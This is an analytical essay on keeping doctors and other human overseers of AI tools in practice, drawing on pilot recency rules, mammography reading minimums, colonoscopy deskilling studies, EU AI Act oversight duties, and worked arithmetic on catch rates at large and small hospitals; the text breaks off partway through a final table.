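Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience*, an American pilot needs recent practice at each kind of flying she wants to do:

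| Activity | Practice required | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying passengers | Three takeoffs and three landings | 90 days |
| Carrying passengers at night | Three takeoffs and three landings at night | 90 days |
| Flying on instruments, as in cloud | Six approaches, plus holding and course tracking | 6 months |
| Carrying passengers while using night vision goggles | Several tasks, including three switches to unaided flight and back | 2 months |

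The pilot must have worked the controls herself, so a landing she watched from the other seat does not count. If her practice in ordinary landings has lapsed, she can catch up by flying without passengers in daylight. If her instrument practice has been out of date for more than six months, she must pass a check with an examiner or instructor. For airline pilots, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aeroplane within 90 days.

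A pilot with 200 recent daytime landings can't carry passengers at night until she has practised at night. A hospital that copied this rule would keep one count of all the head scans a doctor had read and another of those that showed a bleed. But the pilots' rule counts only ordinary flying, and three smooth landings in good weather are little evidence of how someone would cope with a failed engine.

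### The minimum for mammogram readers

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 900.12 Quality standards* requires American doctors who interpret mammograms to read at least 960 examinations every 24 months. New readers must first read 240 under supervision within six months. A reader who falls below the minimum must read another 240 under supervision, or enough to bring her total back to 960 if that is fewer.

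The rule counts examinations, whatever they show. Screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, so a reader who does only the minimum sees fewer than two cancers a year. Architectural distortion is a sign that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, so she sees it at most once every four years.

| Reader | Examinations a year | Cancers a year | Architectural distortions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
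| At the American minimum | 480 | About 1.7 | 0.24 at most |
| At ten times the minimum | 4,800 | About 17 | 2.4 at most |

Even a reader who reads ten times the required number of mammograms therefore sees this sign about twice a year. To see it once a month, she would have to read at least 24,000 a year. Raising the minimum number of readings is a very inefficient way to give people practice with a rare type of case.

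Requalification has the same weakness. If a lapsed reader's 240 supervised examinations came from ordinary screening, she would have a 43% chance of seeing no cancers. The rule allows, but doesn't require, the count to include examinations of women with symptoms. These women have cancer more often, so many readers probably see more cancers than these figures imply.

### Evidence for the threshold

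The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American mammography, explained its reasoning in *Quality Standards and Certification Requirements for Mammography Facilities; Personnel Requirements* (1996). One commenter on the agency's 1993 interim rules asked for a better measure of radiologists' competence than "an artificial number." The agency conceded that numbers alone can't guarantee competence but considered a minimum amount of experience necessary. It also decided against proficiency tests because it didn't have enough data on how well doctors were reading mammograms to know whether they needed testing. Without such data, the agency probably couldn't have determined that 960 examinations were enough and 800 were not.

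The FDA also proposed auditing each doctor's results, but an audit can't reveal much about low-volume readers. A reader who meets only the minimum volume sees about three screening cancers in two years. Even if she finds only 70% of cancers in the long run, she has a one-in-three chance of finding all three.

Rural doctors objected that they would struggle to reach the minimum, and some asked for an exemption. FDA refused, saying that women in rural areas are entitled to the same quality of care. It noted that the minimum applies to doctors rather than clinics, so a doctor at a quiet clinic can also read mammograms from a busier one or act as a second reader. This seems better than lowering the standard, as long as the doctor can get the extra cases. If she can't, the clinic may lose its only reader, and a minimum protects patients only if someone better is available to read their mammograms.

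### Volume and skill

People who handle more cases may perform better for reasons other than practice. Good readers may get more referrals or choose to specialise, and poor ones may give up. Busy centres may also have better equipment and colleagues who point out mistakes. And if performance means the share of patients in whom a doctor finds something, it depends partly on which patients she sees.

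*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from three Norwegian clinics that show how hard it can be to establish a link between practice and performance. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Before any of the endoscopists had used AI in the trial, the three busiest of the six experienced ones found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across in 31% of patients, compared with 20% for the other three. That difference looks like strong support for requiring a minimum number of colonoscopies.

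But the doctor with the fewest examinations had the highest rate of all, 37%. In a later period, also without AI, the gap between the two groups shrank to 28% against 24%, although the busy doctors still did many more examinations. Doctors who had done fewer than 1,000 colonoscopies in their careers found polyps in more patients than more experienced doctors did. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the less experienced doctors may inspect the bowel more carefully or overestimate the size of polyps.

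A study of how the number of mammograms a reader interprets affects accuracy also has to measure false alarms. If busy readers recalled fewer healthy women but missed more cancers, they might only be using a stricter criterion for recall, and be no better at distinguishing women with cancer from healthy women (d′).

### Practice that AI takes away

AI can reduce an overseer's practice even when cases are common. Adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, are found in roughly a quarter of colonoscopies. Suppose an endoscopist examines 100 patients with adenomas a year. She uses AI on half her working days, and on those days it marks 90% of the adenomas before she notices them. She then has the chance to find adenomas herself in only 55 patients, or in 10 if she uses AI every day. Her records would list 100 patients with adenomas in both cases.

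Pilots' rules avoid this problem by counting only the landings a pilot makes herself. The American mammogram rule counts a mammogram read with an AI's marks on the screen the same as one read without them. A hospital could instead count the cases in which a doctor recorded her own opinion before she saw the AI's.

People who learn a task with AI may not get the practice at all. *Is AI ruining our skills* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and let half of them use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others. They did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill an overseer of a coding agent needs most. The quiz measured what the engineers had learned from one task, not whether they had lost existing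 skills.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. For a trial, the tool switched on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

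The study covered 1,443 patients and 19 endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI tool was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% (145 of 648). This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. The figures after AI follow from the published counts:

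| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the two best centres fell furthest. It does not explain the overall fall, because the two weakest centres should have improved, and they didn't.

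The fall was also larger among the five women (15.1 points) than among the fourteen men (2.9 points), and the men's fall could be due to chance. A few doctors may account for much of the change, but most did too few colonoscopies for their individual results to be reliable.

### Different patients

The most serious objection is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. People who had been waiting may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the centres saw first.

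The differences the researchers could measure don't explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 15% of patients under 60, compared with 36% of those aged 60 or over. But the older group's share of patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower detection by six, and the medians suggest a much smaller change. More of the later patients were men, which should have raised detection. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, with the odds of finding an adenoma 31% lower after the tool arrived.

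The reason for the colonoscopy is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the researchers did not know it for more than a third of the patients. *Augmentation or erosion* adds that the season could matter, since the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

Results from the days with AI do not show whether the doctors had become less skilled or the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than without it in the same months but lower than before it arrived. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would have lowered detection both with and without the tool, but so would a loss of skill that the tool partly made up for.

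It is also unclear what the doctors lost, if anything. They found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062), so any extra adenomas they missed were probably small or low-risk. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when the AI was off. That would be a change of habit rather than a loss of knowledge, and more practice at recognising adenomas would not necessarily reverse it.

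In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to other parts, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. The steady rate of advanced adenomas fits this interpretation. But a better view of the bowel should also have helped on days without AI, when overall detection fell.

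Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. Separate measurement is sensible in any case, because an average over all days would have shown a fall of about 4.5 points in Poland instead of 6.0. Regular practice may not be enough. The Polish doctors already did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, and their detection without it still fell. If that fall was real, doctors may also need feedback on what they miss. Lenharo reports that Yuichi Mori, one of the Polish study's researchers, says there is no established remedy yet. In their reply to the letter, he and his colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating.

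### Studies that found no lasting loss

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through three periods: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The table shows the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
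| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors were clearly better or worse than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than before AI, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A loss as large as the 31% in Poland is therefore unlikely in this group.

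Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is withdrawn. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from their tool, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. And the Norwegian measure ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones, where the Polish loss seems to have been.

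The result is less reassuring about the less experienced doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, which came on average well over a year after the first. Doctors early in their careers would normally improve in that time, and this could have hidden a loss of skill.

A Japanese study also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms and compared 4,712 matched patients over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI became better at it even in the rooms without the tool, and weaker doctors stayed about the same. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. (It also says that the Polish decline was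 greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although all of those had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies.)

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. But an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp, so the matching may instead have failed, with sicker patients ending up in the rooms without AI. In that case, the study's comparison of adenomas is also less reliable.

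Lost skill could also distort research on how much AI helps. In many trials, the same doctors work both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, these trials will exaggerate its benefit. Comparing whole hospitals is one way to avoid this. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomized study that did so, with more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose by four points at hospitals that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others. The rise is about half the 8.1 points that Budzyń and colleagues quote from a pooled analysis of 20 trials. The smaller gain fits their argument, but AI often helps less in routine care than in trials for other reasons, such as doctors not switching it on.

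### Simulators and practice sets

Engines fail too rarely for pilots to stay in practice through real failures, so they train in flight simulators. An instructor can cut an engine just after takeoff, let the pilot deal with it, then reset the simulator and repeat the exercise. American rules also let pilots do their required takeoffs, landings and instrument approaches in approved simulators. For night landings, the simulator has to show the view at night.

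For a radiologist, the equivalent is a set of old images with known answers. One commenter on FDA's interim rules suggested letting doctors read test mammograms instead of meeting the monthly average, but the agency kept the requirement for 960 examinations. Test mammograms could have given doctors much more practice with cancers. In the mammography experiment by Evans and colleagues, each radiologist read 50 cancers in a session of about three hours, as many as a reader at the American minimum would see in about 30 years of screening. A test set could also include ten examples of a sign that a reader would otherwise see once every four years.

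Such practice can't reproduce surprise. A pilot in a simulator expects something to go wrong, and a radiologist with a practice set knows that it contains many cancers. Both can learn what to look for and what to do, but the session won't show whether they would notice the same problem on an ordinary day, when they aren't expecting it. To find that out, an employer would need unannounced tests, like the fictional weapons in airport baggage.

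Skills also fade without practice, and the pilots' rules imply that some fade faster than others. They set limits of two months for carrying passengers with night vision goggles, three for landings and six for instruments. These are regulators' judgements, not measurements of how fast simulator training fades. Evidence from other work shows only that disuse can eventually cause a large loss of skill. In a 2018 study described by Lenharo, accountants who lost an automated system after using it for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

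A hospital could measure how quickly the skill fades. It could train a group of doctors on images of small bleeds, then test them on new images after one, three, six and twelve months, using a different quarter of the group each time because every test is also practice. If d′ had fallen noticeably by six months but not by three, the hospital would have evidence for repeating the training every three months, whereas FDA had no such evidence for choosing 960.

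## The EU AI Act: who must be able to oversee

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires organisations to assign competent people to oversee some AI systems. Unlike the American mammogram rule, which sets a minimum number of examinations, it does not specify how much practice makes someone competent.

These duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as identifying people remotely by their faces. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, including those on medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Under the Act, a company that supplies a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses one is a deployer.

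### Duties of the provider and the deployer

Article 14 mainly binds the provider. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system, such as a button for rejecting a bleed the tool has marked. It can also specify measures for the deployer, such as having a doctor read each scan before seeing the tool's result.

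The deployer's duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

| | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight measures | Build them in or specify them | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Overseers | Enable them to understand the system, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it | Choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
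| Errors | Enable overseers to detect malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias | Monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a risk, and report serious incidents |
| Records | | Keep the system's logs for at least six months |

Awareness of automation bias is probably a weak protection on its own. Warnings helped in some of the mammogram research but not in the experiment with dashboard videos.

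### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 contains one specific staffing rule, which covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The authorities that do this work are probably among the main users of such systems.

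If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If they always make the same errors, 20% will still get through. Checking separately stops one person from copying the other, but two people who look at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake. The rule also increases wrong rejections. If each checker rejects 10% of true matches, two independent checkers will reject 19% between them.

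### One tool at a university hospital and a small clinic

Suppose a company sells its head CT tool to a university hospital, where a brain-imaging specialist sees a bleed every week, and to a small clinic, where a generalist sees one a year. Both doctors get the same screen, instructions and button for rejecting a result.

Each then has to choose an overseer. The hospital chooses the specialist, and the clinic chooses the generalist, its only available doctor. Both doctors have the authority to overrule the tool, and both attend the provider's training course on how the tool works and when it tends to fail. The clinic might also arrange for the generalist to phone a specialist, which could count as the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

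Monitoring is much harder for the clinic. Suppose the tool misses 5% of bleeds and an update raises this to 10%. The specialist would see about five missed bleeds a year instead of two or three, and even the hospital might need more than a year to be sure something had changed. The clinic would see one missed bleed every ten years instead of every twenty. If it kept its logs for only the minimum six months, there would be a 61% chance that they contained no bleeds. The clinic could therefore follow the monitoring instructions exactly and learn almost nothing about how well the tool finds bleeds.

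### Does "context of use" include exposure?

Whether oversight measures are adequate arguably depends on who uses them. Under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks while people use the system. A reject button does little for the clinic's patients if the generalist can't recognise the bleeds that the tool misses, so measures that suit the hospital may be inadequate at the clinic. Article 14 also requires the provider to enable the people who will oversee the system to do so, which suggests that their abilities matter.

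Article 4, on AI literacy, gives this reading some support. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account the staff's "technical knowledge, experience, education and training" and the context in which they will use the system. VDE, a German engineering association, uses Article 4 to interpret the competence that Article 26 requires, which would make an overseer's experience relevant.

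But Article 4 lists experience and context separately, so "context" may mean the setting rather than the person. The article also concerns knowledge of AI, and a doctor can understand an AI tool well without knowing what a small bleed looks like. The amended version adds that nobody has to guarantee "any specific level" of literacy.

There are other reasons to think the Act leaves the question open. The provider has to decide on oversight measures before it sells the system, when it can't know who will be on duty at the clinic. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. And the biometric rule shows that legislators could write a precise staffing requirement when they wanted one. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, observes that the Act clearly calls for oversight but is less clear about the specific duties of organisations that use AI.

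Article 26 seems a better basis than "context of use" for requiring exposure, because the clinic knows its own doctors. "Necessary competence" presumably means competence to oversee this tool, and someone who can't recognise a missed bleed lacks it. But the clinic could answer that the generalist is a licensed doctor who has completed the training. Neither article specifies a number of cases, a period or a test that would show the clinic is wrong.

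Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so the provider could require every overseer to pass a test on scans that the tool got wrong. It has a commercial reason not to, because strict requirements would put off small clinics, while an instruction that "a qualified physician" should review the results would not lose it any sales. A clinic might also argue that a strict requirement interferes with its freedom to organise its staff.

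The Act does mention frequency in its rules on fundamental rights impact assessments. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, public bodies and certain private companies must state how often they plan to use a system and how people will oversee it. But this duty covers systems in Annex III, so it would not apply to a head CT tool that is high-risk only as a medical device. It also concerns how often the deployer uses the system, not how often a type of case appears, and the clinic might use its tool every day but see only one bleed a year.

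### Guidance and standards

Official guidance could settle whether a deployer must consider how often its overseers see each type of case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, help companies decide whether a system is high-risk but don't explain how to oversee one. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), guidance on compliance will follow. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which would be an obvious place to address the question.

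Technical standards are also late. The July amendments give this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

### The timetable in December 2026

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Before the amendments, the second date was 2 August 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The clinic must already support its staff's AI literacy, a duty that has applied since February 2025.

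A medical AI tool that first goes on sale before August 2028 will be subject to the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers every copy of the tool, so a clinic could buy a new copy in 2029 without the clinic or the seller taking on these duties. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include tools sold to public hospitals, have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

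The rules for medical devices could also change. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product safety law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit some of the Act's requirements. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so the provider's duties could shrink while the clinic's stay the same.

A separate reform, proposed in December 2025, would go further by moving medical devices into a part of Annex I where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The Commission could then bring back individual requirements through medical device law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, declined to make this change in the July amendments, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, but the proposal is still pending.

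Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU. If the move becomes law, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply directly to the head CT tool.

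### What makes an overseer effective

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, examines why oversight fails. The paper, which does not interpret the law, calls oversight "meaningful" if a person's involvement improves decisions and is more than a formality, and "effective" if it improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm.

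The paper then describes several assumptions that often prove wrong, including that a system will pass unusual cases to a person. A system may not detect that a case is unusual, and even when it is uncertain, it may have no way to pass the case on. The EDPS recommends confidence scores to help overseers judge each result, but a tool can also give a wrong result a high score.

Another assumption is that people will use their authority to overrule a system. The EDPS points out that they may fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. The generalist could easily feel this way about a tool that has processed far more head scans than she has.

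Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise a framework by Sterz and others, who argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can intervene to reduce the risk.
- epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise the risk and deal with it.
- self-control: she is in command of her own actions, and not exhausted or drunk, for instance.
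- fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

The generalist may meet every condition except epistemic access. The framework explains better than the Act why authority is not enough. But it treats epistemic access as something a person either has or lacks, while real overseers recognise some bleeds and miss others. A regulator would still have to decide how many bleeds the generalist may miss.

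Faas and colleagues add that overseers need work that keeps them motivated. They gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They also wanted to discuss the work with other overseers, which would be difficult for the only doctor at a clinic.

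Gaube and colleagues argue that checking individual results is only one kind of oversight. Somebody should also study the system's results over time and change the system or how people use it, and somebody should enforce the rules. In their head CT example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and safety officers watch for a decline in the tool's performance. A university hospital can probably find people for these roles, but the clinic may not be able to.

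Other organisations could do part of this work. If 500 small clinics each saw one bleed a year and reported every miss they later discovered, the provider would see the total rise from 25 to 50 when the tool's miss rate doubled. Article 26 also doesn't require an overseer to be the deployer's employee, so the clinic could assign the role to a specialist elsewhere, as long as she also saw the scans the tool called normal.

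### False assurance

Critics object that a duty to provide oversight can make people feel safer than they are. The EDPS warns that both deployers and the people affected may assume that an overseer will catch any error. Gaube and colleagues describe an "illusion of human control", in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so. An organisation can then blame the overseer for harm that she had little chance of preventing.

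The EDPS gives the example of the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised the regulator but had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

False assurance can also lead to worse purchases. Suppose a hospital buys a cheaper tool that misses 10% of bleeds instead of a better one that misses 5%, because it expects its doctor to catch half of the misses. If she catches only a tenth, 9% of bleeds will go unnoticed. With the better tool and the same doctor, the figure would be 4.5%.

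The Act doesn't rely on oversight alone. Article 14 particularly addresses risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, involving a person does not stop a system from being high-risk. A provider therefore can't avoid the other requirements by promising that a doctor will check the results. Dropping the oversight duty would remove the requirement that somebody has the authority to stop the system.

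Gaube and colleagues' answer is to design oversight deliberately and judge it by how much harm it prevents. This would address much of the objection, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure an overseer's catch rate. The clinic would have to measure it with a test, because waiting for 40 real misses would take about 800 years. Using 40 scans on which the tool had missed a bleed, it could estimate the generalist's catch rate to within about 15 percentage points, although she would probably be more alert during a test than on an ordinary day.

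## One AI at three hospitals: should safeguards differ?

Hospitals with very different staff already use the same AI tools, and some have published their results. The largest comparison of specialist and general hospitals comes from stroke care in England. Many strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Comprehensive stroke centres can remove the clot with a device threaded through the blood vessels, a treatment called thrombectomy. Many patients arrive first at a primary stroke centre, which usually has no specialist in brain imaging. Its doctors have to recognise the blockage and transfer the patient to a comprehensive centre.

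### Stroke software in England and Sweden

In *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues studied 26 hospitals that adopted Brainomix 360 Stroke, software that looks for blocked arteries and early brain damage on scans. At the 20 primary centres, patients had 2.34 times the odds of a thrombectomy if their doctors had used the software (95% confidence interval 1.78 to 3.10), after adjustment for age, severity and other differences. At the six comprehensive centres, the odds were 1.28 times as high (1.03 to 1.58). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two types of centre.

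The way doctors chose patients may explain part of it. They used the software for only 54% of patients. Those patients had more severe strokes but had been in better health beforehand, which probably made them better candidates for treatment. At some hospitals, doctors may have had to send scans to the software by hand, and they had more reason to do so if they already suspected a blockage. Another method of adjustment lowered the overall odds ratio from 1.57 to 1.29.

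The software also lets doctors at both hospitals view the same images, so some of the benefit may come from a distant specialist seeing the scan sooner. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that patients left primary centres 64 minutes sooner when doctors used the AI, and that thrombectomy rates at the 26 hospitals rose from 2.3% to 4.6%. The rate at England's other hospitals also rose, from 1.6% to 2.6%, and 69% of those hospitals had adopted some stroke AI by then.

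*Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same software in a Swedish region with one comprehensive centre and six primary ones. In the final year, 205 thrombectomy patients came directly to the comprehensive centre and between 5 and 52 came through each primary centre. The time from first scan to treatment fell from 120 to 99 minutes for patients from primary centres, but for those who came directly to the comprehensive centre it fell significantly only during working hours. Recovery did not measurably improve in either group. The study analysed the six primary centres together, so its results don't show whether a centre with 5 patients gained more than one with 52.

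Neither study counts the blockages that the AI missed or the share of them that doctors caught. Koszarska, Kotlińska and colleagues come closer in *AI-based software to support mechanical thrombectomy transfer decision*. They ran the software on old scans from 95 patients whom five small Polish centres had referred for thrombectomy. It found a large blocked artery in 77 (81%), so the doctors had presumably recognised up to 18 blockages that it would have missed. But the study leaves out patients whom the doctors failed to refer. Doctors might also have been less willing to refer a patient if they had seen the software find nothing.

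### Mammography AI in Germany and the United States

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use an AI tool. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the tool and 5.7 when neither did. The researchers broke the results down by the women's age, breast density and screening round, but not by site or by how many mammograms each radiologist read.

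Their data do offer a rare look at radiologists catching an AI's misses in ordinary work. The tool labelled more than half of the mammograms as normal, and radiologists found a few cancers among them:

| | At least one radiologist used the AI | Neither used it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms the AI labelled normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers that radiologists found among these | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

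The label may have made radiologists less careful. Those who used the tool spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled normal and 30 seconds on mammograms with no label. But the difference in cancers could be due to chance, and radiologists chose when to use the tool. Forty-five cancers are far too few to compare 12 sites or 119 radiologists.

*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) covers 109 American sites belonging to five practices. Detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations after the sites introduced AI, and the change was similar across the practices. However, the researchers excluded 83 radiologists who had read too few mammograms, and their results would have been the best evidence on low exposure. Most of the researchers also work for the company that makes the tool.

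At the American sites, a breast specialist also looked at mammograms that the AI rated as suspicious but the radiologist had passed. These made up 8% of examinations. The specialist would never see a cancer that the AI overlooked.

No published study appears to compare the same safeguards at sites where overseers often see a condition and sites where they rarely do. For now, the argument for using different safeguards at different sites has to rely on indirect evidence and arithmetic.

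### Risk per patient and total harm

Suppose three hospitals use an AI tool that misses 10% of bleeds on head scans. Every figure in this example is an assumption.

| | Specialist centre | District hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a bleed each year | 400 | 20 | 2 |
| Bleeds the AI misses | 40 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Share of those that the doctors catch | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Bleeds nobody catches each year | 8 | 1 | 0.16 |
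| Bleeds nobody catches, as a share of patients with a bleed | 2% | 5% | 8% |

A patient with a bleed is four times as likely to go undiagnosed at the clinic as at the centre. But the centre misses eight bleeds a year, while the clinic misses one about every six years. A health service would start with the clinic if it cared most about equal risk, or with the centre if it wanted to prevent the most harm at a single site.

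Where money is better spent depends on how a safeguard's cost grows. Suppose one head scan in 50 at every hospital shows a bleed, and a second reader would catch 80% of the bleeds that the AI and the first doctor both missed.

| | Specialist centre | District hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans to read again each year | 20,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Extra bleeds found each year | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
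| Second readings per extra bleed found | 3,125 | 1,250 | 780 |

If hospitals pay for each reading, they get the most benefit for their money at the clinic. An equally effective safeguard with a fixed cost of £10,000 a year per site would cost about £1,600 for each extra bleed found at the centre and £78,000 at the clinic. It is therefore better to compare sites by risk per patient when a safeguard costs the same for every scan, and by total harm when it costs the same for every site.

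The AI's miss rate probably differs somewhat between hospitals. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that a tool can do better on images from one make of X-ray machine than another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI needed a new alert threshold when researchers tried it at 12 NHS sites, because the data had shifted. If the head scan tool missed 20% of bleeds at the clinic instead of 10%, and the doctor still caught a fifth of them, 16% of patients with a bleed would go undiagnosed.

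The example also assumes that doctors never dismiss a correct alert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed 13 of 316 correct cancer findings, or 4%. If the clinic's doctor dismissed the AI's correct alerts at the same rate, she would miss another 3.6% of bleeds, a large addition to the original 8%.

### One AI miss in five years

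The clinic cannot find out from its own records whether its doctors catch the AI's misses. It has one such miss every five years, so five would take 25 years. Even if the doctors caught all five, they might just have been lucky. If they fail to catch a share p of the AI's misses, the chance of no failures in n misses is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record still allows at 95% confidence:

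p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 5, this is about 45%.

| AI misses, all of them caught | True failure rate could still be | Time needed at the clinic | Time needed at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
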